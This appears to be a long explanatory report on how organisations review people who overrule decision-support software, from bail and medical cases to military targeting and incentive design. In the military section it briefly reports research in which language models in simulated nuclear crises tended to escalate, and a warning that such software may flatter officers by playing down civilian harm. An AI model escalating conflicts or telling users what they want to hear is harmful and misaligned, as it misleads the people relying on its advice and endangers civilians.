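They would do slightly better to review every loss, including those where a buyer followed the software. This would remind them that the software makes mistakes too, but they would still never discuss the six losses that the first buyer prevented.

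In a study cited by Ellis and Davidi, managers recommended more intensive reviews after worse results. In a comparison reproduced by Salter and Klein, businesses typically call reviews after a failure or a stressful project, while Army leaders plan them before the event. Planning reviews in advance prevents the result from determining which decisions people discuss.

NHS England's *After action review* (2015) recommends a review when results have been particularly successful or unsuccessful. This is better than reviewing only failures, but it would still miss many good overrides, because results tend to look ordinary when an override prevents a loss. If the buyer refuses a bad order, for example, the shelves don't fill up with unsold coats. Spectacular successes are more likely to attract attention, and some of those will come from reckless decisions that happened to work.

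### When nobody sees the result

The example assumes that the company knows what would have happened if the buyer had followed the software. Often nobody knows this, because of the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge overrules ten recommendations to release, and eight of the defendants would have behaved well if released. All ten are in jail, so none can miss a court date, and a review would find ten overrides and no visible failures.

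*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that, because of the same problem, a conscientious person may supervise a machine indefinitely without learning whether it makes better decisions than they do.

The paper's main example is a doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy. A machine makes a recommendation, but the doctor doesn't know whether the machine is more accurate than they are. A biopsy reveals whether the patient is ill, and therefore whether the machine was right. Without a biopsy, the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same. The doctor does what seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

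Suppose the doctor judges 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy patients correctly. A better machine would manage 90% of each, and a worse one 70%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients if the doctor currently trusts the machine and follows all its recommendations:

| | Better machine, 20% of patients ill | Worse machine, 70% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| **Biopsy finds disease** | 180 | 490 |
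| **Biopsy finds nothing** | 80 | 90 |
| **No biopsy, patient was ill** | 20 | 210 |
| **No biopsy, patient was healthy** | 720 | 210 |

The doctor sees only the top two rows, and with the better machine, those rows lower the doctor's trust. Each false alarm counts heavily against the machine, because a worse machine would raise three times as many. Each correct warning counts only slightly in its favour, because a worse machine would also have caught most of those patients. The 720 healthy patients it correctly spared a biopsy don't affect the doctor's trust, because they aren't in the rows the doctor sees.

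Eventually the doctor loses confidence in the machine and returns to their own judgement. They then biopsy some patients the machine would have spared, and find that it was right about nine out of ten of the patients they test. Their trust recovers, they follow the machine again, the false alarms accumulate, and the cycle repeats. With these accuracies, the doctor never settles on whether to follow the machine if fewer than about a third of patients are ill.

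With the worse machine, the many correct warnings outweigh the false alarms, and the doctor never learns about the 210 ill patients it missed. When more than about 65% of patients are ill, a doctor who starts to trust this machine may become more and more certain that it is the better judge.

These failures arise partly because the doctor ignores cases in which they don't act. In the first column, the better machine recommends 260 biopsies, while a worse one would recommend 380. A doctor who knew roughly how common the disease was could tell the two apart by counting recommendations. An organisation that logs all the machine's recommendations, including those to do nothing, can therefore learn more than the doctor in the model.

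In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, de Véricourt says people may overrule algorithms inappropriately because they haven't had the chance to learn how good the algorithms are, not only because they distrust machines. A reviewer who sees frequent overrides shouldn't assume the person is prejudiced against software.

### Too few overrides to judge

Even if every result is visible, it takes many overrides to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose an employee's overrides are right 60% of the time. An employer who wants an 80% chance of recognising that skill, and accepts a 5% risk of crediting skill to someone who is only guessing, would need to review about 150 overrides. An employee who overrules the software three times a month would take more than four years to make that many, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then.

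Smaller samples are easy to misread. Over 20 overrides, the employee who is right 60% of the time has about a one in four chance of being right in ten or fewer. Someone who guesses has about the same chance of being right in 12 or more, so a manager comparing the two could easily promote the wrong one.

Large differences show up sooner. Fewer than 20 overrides are enough to distinguish an employee who is right 80% of the time from a coin toss. An employer can also combine the records of a whole department to find out whether its overrides are worth allowing, though this doesn't show which employees have good judgement.

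A coin toss is also the wrong standard if one mistake is worse than the other. In the earlier bail example, a failed release did three times as much harm as a needless detention, so a judge who releases people against advice must be right more than 75% of the time to do more good than harm. A judge who was right 60% of the time would beat a coin toss but still do more harm than good.

### A probability in the file

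Many employers could ask people to record their confidence before they overrule the software, so that no one can claim after a success to have been certain all along. But a recorded probability can also make a sound decision look foolish.

Suppose the buyer orders a product that the software recommends skipping, and writes in the log that it has a 30% chance of selling. If it sells, the company earns €50,000, and if it doesn't, the company loses €10,000. Such orders earn €8,000 on average (0.3 × €50,000 − 0.7 × €10,000), so the decision is good even though it will fail seven times out of ten. When it fails, a manager opens the log, sees "30%" and asks why the buyer placed an order that would probably fail.

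Ellis and Davidi warn that knowing the result strongly affects how people view past events, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If a product fails, a low estimate in the log makes it easier for reviewers to think the buyer should have known. Once buyers notice this, they may write 60% when they believe 30%, or stop ordering risky products that are worth the risk.

The log should therefore include what the person stood to gain and lose, and what they expected to happen if they followed the recommendation. Managers should also compare the recorded probabilities with results across many decisions, because a single failed order can't show that a buyer is overconfident. If the buyer gives 40 orders a 30% chance of success, about 12 should succeed. If only four do, the buyer is overconfident.

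The software's risk rating also stays in the file, and critics can point to it if an override fails. Recording the person's estimate beside it at least shows that they considered the risk and reached a different conclusion.

### Designing a fairer review

An organisation can correct many of these errors, but each remedy takes time or gives something up.

Recording reasons before anyone knows the result is probably the easiest way to help a review tell a sound override from a lucky one. Two sentences may be enough if they state what the person knew that the software didn't, such as "the pending charge is for an arrest that hasn't happened". To avoid discouraging good overrides, the organisation can ask for the same two sentences in a random share of cases where people followed the software. People may still write mainly to protect themselves, especially if they expect a hostile reader.

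Choosing cases at random prevents failures from dominating the reviews. Suppose an insurer's staff receive 1,000 recommendations a month and overrule 100. A random 5% of all cases would include only about five overrides, so the insurer could instead randomly pick 25 overrides and 25 cases where staff followed the software. If 60% of overrides are right, about 15 of the 25 reviewed will be right. After six months, the insurer would have reviewed 150 overrides, enough to tell whether the department is right more than half the time when it overrules the software, provided the insurer can find out which overrides were right.

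The main drawback is time. Fifty reviews would take 15 hours a month for anyone who attended them all, at 18 minutes each, the average in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's studies. Busy managers may resent spending some of that time on decisions that went well. Serious failures would still need their own investigation, but the insurer should leave them out of its success rate unless the random draw also selected them.

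Hiding the result from reviewers reduces outcome bias. Someone prepares the file as it stood when the person overrode the recommendation, and a reviewer who wasn't involved judges the reasons for the override. The organisation must also review successes, or the reviewer can guess that the decision failed. Blind review can't replace the ordinary discussion, since the people who took part usually know what happened. An organisation could hold the blind review first and then reveal the result, which may point to something that everybody had missed. Preparing these files takes work, and in a small office the reviewer may already have heard the result.

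An organisation can test whether the software improves decisions overall by showing its recommendation in only a random selection of cases, as Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial in Wisconsin did with bail recommendations. Such a test needs many cases, and some people have to decide without advice that might have helped them. It also doesn't show whether any particular override was sound.

A related approach is to have people decide before seeing the recommendation, act on their own judgement, and compare the two afterwards. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who does this will eventually learn whether the machine is better, however common the disease is. Until then, if the machine is better, patients receive worse decisions than it would have made. A hospital might accept that for a short trial but not permanently.

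When little is at stake, an organisation can test overrides directly. If a shop manager and the software disagree about a price, the company could choose between the two prices at random and compare sales over many products. A court can't decide at random whom to jail. It can sometimes compare lenient judges with strict ones, as Angelova and her co-authors did, but this requires thousands of cases.

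### Reviewing the machine as well

A review of an override should also check whether the software's recommendation was good. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the Army's method for this purpose as "after-action review for AI" (AAR/AI). People watch an AI agent at work, say what they think should happen, establish what happened, and try to explain why. In the group's 2022 experiment, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, people who followed this procedure were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as people who didn't.

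This could help reviewers distinguish a sound override from a lucky one. If the review shows that the software regularly makes a certain kind of mistake, and the person overruled it because they recognised that mistake, the success was probably not luck. But the experiment tested whether people could find an AI's faults, not whether they could judge a colleague's decision to overrule it.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) extends the idea to teams made up of a person and an AI agent. It proposes a tool for reviewing the short missions they carry out together. The team alternates missions with reviews, so that the person gradually learns how the agent makes decisions. This alternation is easier to arrange in a simulation than in a court, where a judge may wait months to learn what a defendant went on to do. No employer appears to have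 published results from using either version to review staff who overruled software.

Reviews become harder when several AI systems give advice and the result arrives late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played six games with recommendations from several AI advisers. After each game, they rated their trust in each adviser and identified situations where they thought it had been wrong. As the title indicates, people can be biased when judging which adviser was at fault. A reviewer of such a case would need a record of what each system recommended at the time, because someone who remembers overruling "the AI" may have rejected one system's advice and followed another's.

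## Would military commanders learn to conform?

A review of a failed attack can cite the software's odds against the commander who ignored them. Salinas and Gioe (2025), in *The End of Audacity*, build their warning on that possibility. Their argument has five steps:

1. Decision aids favour options that are likely to succeed and cost few lives.
2. When a commander defies such advice and the operation fails, an inquiry cites the machine's odds.
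3. Other officers notice, and find it harder to overrule the software.
4. The army's idea of a reasonable risk shrinks.
5. The army becomes more predictable, which makes it easier to defeat.

### Three battles with imaginary advice

Salinas and Gioe illustrate the first step with three famous gambles. At Marathon in 490 BCE, about 10,000 Athenians and allies left high ground to charge more than 20,000 Persians. At Little Round Top in 1863, Colonel Joshua Chamberlain's regiment of barely 350 men was almost out of ammunition and charged downhill with bayonets. In June 1944, General Dwight Eisenhower launched the D-Day landings during a short break in a storm. Salinas and Gioe think a decision aid would have advised against all three. No such aid existed, so they had to guess, and their guess is doubtful in at least two cases.

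Chamberlain had orders to hold the hill "at all hazards". Suppose withdrawing gave the regiment a 90% chance of surviving but the army only a 20% chance of keeping the hill, while charging made both chances 50%. Software designed to protect the regiment would recommend withdrawal, while software designed to hold the hill, as Chamberlain's orders required, would recommend the charge. Salinas and Gioe partly accept this point, since they say an army's priorities shape the tools it builds.

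Eisenhower had already postponed D-Day by a day because forecasters expected bad weather. When the forecasters, who had Atlantic data that the Germans lacked, predicted a 36-hour break, he went ahead, although many of his staff wanted to wait longer. He followed the forecast both times, and a decision aid with the same data might have agreed with him.

All three gambles also succeeded. Salinas and Gioe acknowledge this survivorship bias and name Gallipoli, Market Garden and Barbarossa as bold plans that failed. Suppose 20 commanders each take a gamble with a one-in-five chance of success. About four will win, and if a military academy teaches only those four battles, the odds will look wrong to its students. To find out whether commanders know something that the odds leave out, researchers would have to count all 20 gambles.

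Market Garden also shows that an army can punish caution. Before this airborne assault on Dutch bridges in September 1944, the British intelligence officer Brian Urquhart warned of German tanks near Arnhem. His superiors sent him on sick leave.

### Blame and bold machines

Michael Hay, a research psychologist at a US Army leadership centre, explains the incentive to conform in *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, an article for the Modern War Institute. Commanders who trust their own expertise and turn out to be wrong may look negligent or reckless, while those who followed the AI can say they used the best tool available.

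This incentive pushes commanders to follow the software's recommendation, which won't always be the cautious option. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which language models in simulated nuclear crises tended to escalate when time was short. They also warn that software may give officers the answers they want, for example by playing down the likely harm to civilians. An army that followed such advice would become more aggressive.

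Suppose the army gains three units from a successful attack and loses two from a failed one, so it wants commanders to attack whenever the chance of success is above 40%. A commander also expects blame after a failure, and the amount depends on what the software advised:

| The software's advice | Blame for a failed attack | Commander attacks if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| **No software** | 1 unit | 50% |
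| **Don't attack** | 2 units | 57% |
| **Attack** | None | 40% |

Cautious advice makes this commander more timid than having no software would. Advice to attack removes the fear of blame, so the commander does what the army wants. Salinas and Gioe agree that AI can sometimes make commanders bolder, but for a different reason. Uncertainty has often paralysed commanders, and better information can give them the confidence to take a risk.

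In the second step of the argument, an inquiry holds the machine's odds against the commander. This would often be unfair, because a single failure doesn't show that the machine's estimate was better than the commander's. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that an AI-generated plan may fail even if it was the best available, or succeed even if it rests on a spurious correlation.

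Salinas and Gioe recommend that software show its assumptions, its gaps in data and how uncertain its estimates are. This could also protect a commander later, because an estimate of "10% to 60%" is weak evidence against them at an inquiry. Salinas and Gioe also want officers to learn when and how to disagree with a machine.

The final step, that caution would make commanders predictable, is plausible but untested. Hay cites studies in which people who used generative AI produced work that was more polished but also more alike. An enemy with similar software might then guess an army's plans, whether cautious or bold.

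Neither article names an officer whom an inquiry criticised for defying an AI. Hay acknowledges how little anyone knows, and wants the Army to study, at its combat training centres, how soldiers use AI when exhausted and under pressure.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Several experiments have tested whether military personnel trust software too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge within 7 or 10 seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadets then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young people from nine countries.

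When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference.

The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, although the estimates of 8% and 18% adjust for this difference.

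Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%, and conclude that distrust is more common than excessive trust. These figures probably exaggerate distrust. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The AI's advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted cadets in about half of their 520 or so easier rounds with AI advice, but they counted 516. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and no reason to change it.

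A larger experiment, in a more realistic setting, found distrust of software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real targeting system. The study involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap.

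Labels like those an AI might add to video made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions in an Australian experiment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had labels that identified objects but didn't recommend shooting, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. However, they had been warned that labels might be inaccurate, and with only 81 people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

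Automation can still mislead professional crews. Hay describes NASA experiments in which pilots used either a paper checklist or an electronic one with automated prompts. Pilots using the electronic version were more likely to act on a wrong cue and talked less to each other before deciding.

The military experiments suggest that soldiers don't automatically defer to software. But they provide little evidence about whether officers would learn to conform, because no participant faced consequences for disagreeing. West Point cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part, whatever they answered. Researchers could test the argument more directly by giving senior officers two accounts of the same failed attack, one of which mentions that the software had advised against it, and asking them to write the commander's evaluation.

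### Pressure to find more targets

In targeting, the software usually recommends an attack and an officer overrules it by holding fire, so pressure to conform would lead to more strikes. Salinas and Gioe imagine the opposite case, in which software that recommends caution holds back a bold commander.

In the 2026 Defense One article *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official describes this kind of pressure, saying that commanders demand more targets as a conflict goes on and the first list runs out. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them.

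The Pentagon's AI strategy also emphasises speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, plans AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the department will measure how quickly its main AI projects deploy and how long their operational cycles take, with monthly reports to a senior official. These measures apply to projects, not to individual officers, but a project leader who has to report cycle times every month has a reason to see careful checking as delay.

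Faster targeting also leaves fewer people to object. Kahn and colleagues describe an American corps in which 20 people, using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to find targets, performed about as well as a unit that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise.

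Shereshevsky worries about attacks that are legal but unnecessary. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack enemy forces but don't require them to attack every lawful target. Human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Armies have often shown restraint partly because they couldn't strike everything. With a list that long, restraint depends much more on officers' willingness to turn down lawful targets. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical concern, not an experimental finding.

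The war with Iran made these questions urgent. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in the first days of the war, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military site. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify targets.

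None of this reporting identifies an officer whom the military penalised for rejecting a target. The pressure may also come from rules set by the superiors of the people who approve strikes. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected fighters in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the confidence threshold Israeli commanders had chosen. An officer who applies such a threshold is following an order, regardless of their opinion of the software.

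### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriots

Three older cases show what happened to people who overruled or followed military machines. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and he didn't trust the new system, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

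Petrov said that a general praised him at first, but that investigators then reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. He received no reward, and believed that honouring him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system. He left the military soon afterwards, though he denied that it had forced him out.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigation makes this less clear. The system's data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, while crew members reported a descending fighter. Some of them seem to have misread or misheard the data under stress,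 rather than considered the system's answer and disagreed with it.

The Navy punished nobody. The Defense Secretary set aside a proposed letter of censure for one officer, and the captain, Will Rogers, later received a medal for his time in command. Captains in the Gulf may have had more to fear from holding fire than from firing. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, and the Navy had removed and reprimanded the ship's captain for failing to defend it.

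During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified each aircraft as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to respond. British investigators blamed problems including overly broad criteria for recognising missiles and gaps in the crew's training. A Pentagon advisory panel later criticised the system's heavy reliance on automation. Public accounts of these inquiries don't mention that the Patriot crews were punished.

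The Patriot case fits Hay's idea that following the machine protects people from blame, but the other two don't fit the wider argument well. The Vincennes crew went against correct data with terrible results and was not punished, while Petrov was right and received a reprimand, officially for his paperwork. Armed forces also have reasons to protect their people that are unrelated to software, such as avoiding an admission of fault to a hostile country. Three cases are too few to separate those reasons from the effect of the machine's advice.

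### What US policy covers

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets or ranks plans but leaves the firing to people. Policymakers have assumed that such software preserves human judgement because a person still decides.

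That may change. President Trump ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026, though it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In June, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill proposed rules for AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The Senate's version would ban using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS notes that this version doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

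Officially, following the software gives an officer no protection. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to go further and name one accountable person for each attack that involves AI targeting. This would make it harder to blame the machine, but it wouldn't necessarily encourage independent judgement, because the accountable officer could still expect more trouble for a mistaken override than for following a mistaken recommendation.

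CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units document both the flaws in AI systems and the mistakes of the people who use them. If a unit recorded failed overrides as user mistakes but failed recommendations as software flaws, officers would have a strong reason to agree with the software.

The *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would provide for studies of how well troops perform with AI and how much skill they keep when it is taken away. Researchers could use the same studies to ask whether troops feel free to reject the AI's advice.

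No US military service appears to have published an evaluation or promotion rule that mentions following or rejecting AI advice, though one could exist in their detailed regulations. Gordon (2026) explains in Stars and Stripes that each service runs its own promotion system. Selection boards often consider performance evaluations, past assignments, education, awards and leadership experience. In May 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to also consider "joint warfighting ability", according to Task & Purpose's *Hegseth directs ‘joint warfighting ability’ be considered for officer, NCO promotions* (2026).

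Officers could learn to conform without a written rule. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that performance evaluations inform promotion decisions for about 215,000 active-duty officers. A superior who disliked an officer's override could write that the officer "disregarded available analysis", and the promotion board might never learn that the analysis came from a machine or that the officer had good reason to doubt it.

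## How can institutions reward informed risk-taking and honest failure?

Salinas and Gioe want armies to reward informed risk-taking and honest failure, but they don't describe a pay scheme or promotion rule that would do it. Economists have studied the closely related problem of getting employees to try something new when the first attempt will often fail.

### Two years of work

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employee who works for two periods and can use either a standard method or an untested one. Suppose a shop's buyer can follow the stock-ordering software, which leads to a successful year 60% of the time. The buyer suspects the software misjudges new brands and could overrule it on all of them, with a 50% chance of success in the first year. If this works, the buyer is probably right about new brands, and the chance of success in the second year rises to 90%. If it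 fails, the buyer goes back to following the software.

| | Expected successes, year 1 | Expected successes, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow the software** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| **Overrule it, then continue or go back** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| **Overrule it, with dismissal after a failure** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| **Follow it, with dismissal after a failure** | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

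Overruling the software slightly reduces expected successes in the first year but more than makes up for it in the second, because a buyer who turns out to be wrong can stop overruling it. But if the shop dismisses buyers who fail after an override and keeps those who fail after following the software, a buyer can expect 0.95 successes from overruling and 1.20 from following, and so follows. If the shop dismissed everyone who failed, the figures would be 0.95 and 0.96, and the buyer would have almost no reason to prefer either. Most of the deterrent therefore comes from protecting buyers who fail after following the software.

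Manso finds that the threat of dismissal can help or hurt because it discourages idleness but also pushes employees towards the conventional method, which is less likely to fail at first.

A buyer with a secure job may still need encouragement to overrule the software if doing so takes more work. Suppose the extra effort is equivalent to losing €10 for each year of overruling. That averages €15 over two years, because half the time the buyer stops after the first. If the shop pays a €60 bonus for every successful year, following the software earns the buyer €72 on average, while overruling it earns €75, or €60 after subtracting the effort. If the shop instead pays €120 for a success in the second year and nothing for one in the first, following still earns €72, but overruling earns €90, or €75 after subtracting the effort.

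The second bonus resembles the contract Manso derives. It pays nothing for an early success because a buyer who follows the software is more likely to have one. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration, since a buyer who overrules the software achieves them 45% of the time, compared with 36% for one who follows it. For very risky methods, the cheapest contract may pay for an early failure. That payment alone would attract people who do nothing, so the employer must also offer a large reward for later success.

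The employer also has to commit to the scheme in advance. Manso shows that when employers can promise pay only one period at a time, getting people to explore costs more and is sometimes impossible. A buyer won't accept a bad first year in return for a second-year bonus that the shop might cancel.

Tolerating failure becomes more valuable when colleagues can copy a discovery. In the example, the buyer gives up 0.1 successes in the first year to gain 0.15 in the second. If nine other buyers could use the same lesson, all ten would gain 1.5 successes in total, and the loss would still be 0.1.

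However, the model justifies tolerating a failure only if people can learn from it. A buyer who orders new brands every year can use those lessons, but a judge who releases one defendant against advice may learn little that applies to the next. The judge still deserves protection from bad luck, because a sound decision can turn out badly.

### Lemonade stands and life scientists

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in experiments with 379 people at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and price that worked well in the business district. A stand near the school could earn more, but only with a very different recipe and price, so people who moved there risked earning less until they found them.

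| How participants earned money | Share of first ten rounds spent away from the business district | Share who finished at the school |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed wage** | 60% | 60% |
| **Half of all profits** | 51% | 40% |
| **Half of profits from the last ten rounds only** | 82% | 80% |
| **The same, but the game ends early if first-half profits are low** | 47% | 45% |
| **The same, with a payout if the game ends early** | 59% | 65% |

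Participants whose early losses cost them nothing, and who earned money from later success, were the most likely to find the best location. Adding a threat of dismissal removed nearly all of this advantage, and a payout restored about half of it. (The last column leaves out people whose game ended early.)

People can also infer from a pay scheme what their employer thinks will work. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another group two of the schemes and had each person roll a die to decide which applied. Of those whose roll gave them the scheme that ignored early profits, 69% still finished at the school.

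Huang (2025) registered *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which repeats the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026.

Ederer and Manso designed the game so that the recommended location wasn't the best one. If it had been, the same pay scheme would have encouraged people to waste ten rounds looking elsewhere. An employer should therefore use such a scheme only where they have some reason to think the software misses something, since many overrides make decisions worse.

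*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for the same effect among leading American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of specific projects. It supports them for at least five years, is lenient at their first review and keeps paying them for a while if it drops them. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are usually shorter and tied to a particular project.

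Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They estimate that HHMI's approach, which tolerates failure, nearly doubled the number of papers that reached the top 1% by citations. The HHMI scientists also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. An institution that tolerates failure should therefore expect more failures, even when the policy is working.

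This evidence is weaker than the laboratory experiment because HHMI chose its scientists. The researchers adjusted for past achievements, but HHMI may have recognised promise that didn't show in the scientists' records.

Neither study involved advice from a machine. The previous manager's letter comes closest, since it recommended an action that participants could reject. But participants who rejected it did not risk blame from a boss who trusted the letter.

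### Accountability and automation bias

An organisation that can't redesign its pay can still choose whether to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision (process accountability) or for their results (outcome accountability).

Some form of accountability seems necessary, because people who aren't held accountable can accept a machine's output without checking it. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which students monitored a simulated flight. Half of them had an automated aid that gave correct instructions 94% of the time. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. The students followed about four of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to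 89.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduced errors of this kind in a 2000 study with a similar task. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of them. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar pattern among people who felt accountable.

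*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a study of 52 students identifying friends and enemies in simulated combat, also found a benefit from accountability. Students made more errors with an automated aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%, but accountability removed this difference.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The experiment may have had little effect because pilots already have a strong sense of responsibility.

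These experiments concern people who trust a machine too much. More scrutiny could make things worse when a judge follows a recommendation out of fear rather than trust.

### Answering for reasons or for results

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish two mistakes in responding to changing conditions. People can stick too closely to the rules or stray too far from them. In a task where people had to learn from imperfect clues, process accountability encouraged the first mistake and outcome accountability the second. Someone given a software recommendation would make the first mistake by following it when it is clearly wrong, and the second by overruling it on a whim.

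In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for good process over ten months. They randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament to groups, and asked them questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone took the same 90-minute training course. One group was then scored on accuracy, another on good process, and a third on both.

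Half of the process score measured habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated how useful they found each person's written reasons. Chang and colleagues then scored the average forecast of each group from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible):

| What forecasters answered for | Error score | Equivalent confidence in the right answer |
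|---|---|---|
| **Process** | 0.330 | 59% |
| **Process and results** | 0.297 | 61% |
| **Results** | 0.277 | 63% |

The last column restates the scores in terms of a question with two possible answers. On such a question, someone who always gave the right answer a 63% chance would score about 0.277.

Forecasters who answered for results were somewhat more accurate than those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for their process stay close to accepted practice so that they can say they did all they could. They may therefore learn less from trial and error. But the forecasters who answered for their process wrote explanations that helped others more, and trained forecasters who read them improved their own predictions.

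An organisation that wants to learn from overrides needs people to explain them, because developers can't fix a gap in the software if nobody describes it. Forecasters accountable for both their process and their results were slightly less accurate than those accountable for results alone, but they were better at sharing what they knew.

The choice also depends on which outcomes the organisation can observe. Forecasters eventually learned the answer to every question, so good and bad luck averaged out and a good explanation couldn't hide a bad record. A judge who was judged only on visible outcomes could improve them by detaining more people, so courts have to rely much more on assessing how decisions are made.

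### When the process becomes a form

Process accountability can become box-ticking. Chang and colleagues based their process score partly on the number of web links in each written justification, because forecasters who had added links in earlier years tended to be accurate. They didn't tell participants exactly what they were counting. If participants had known, the easiest way to improve their scores would have been to paste in more links without reading anything.

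Suppose a hospital asks doctors to choose a reason from a menu whenever they overrule a treatment recommendation. Doctors discover that nobody questions "clinical judgement", and a year later they are choosing it for 90% of overrides. The hospital has a reason on record for every override, but most of the records don't show why the doctor disagreed or whether they had thought carefully about it.

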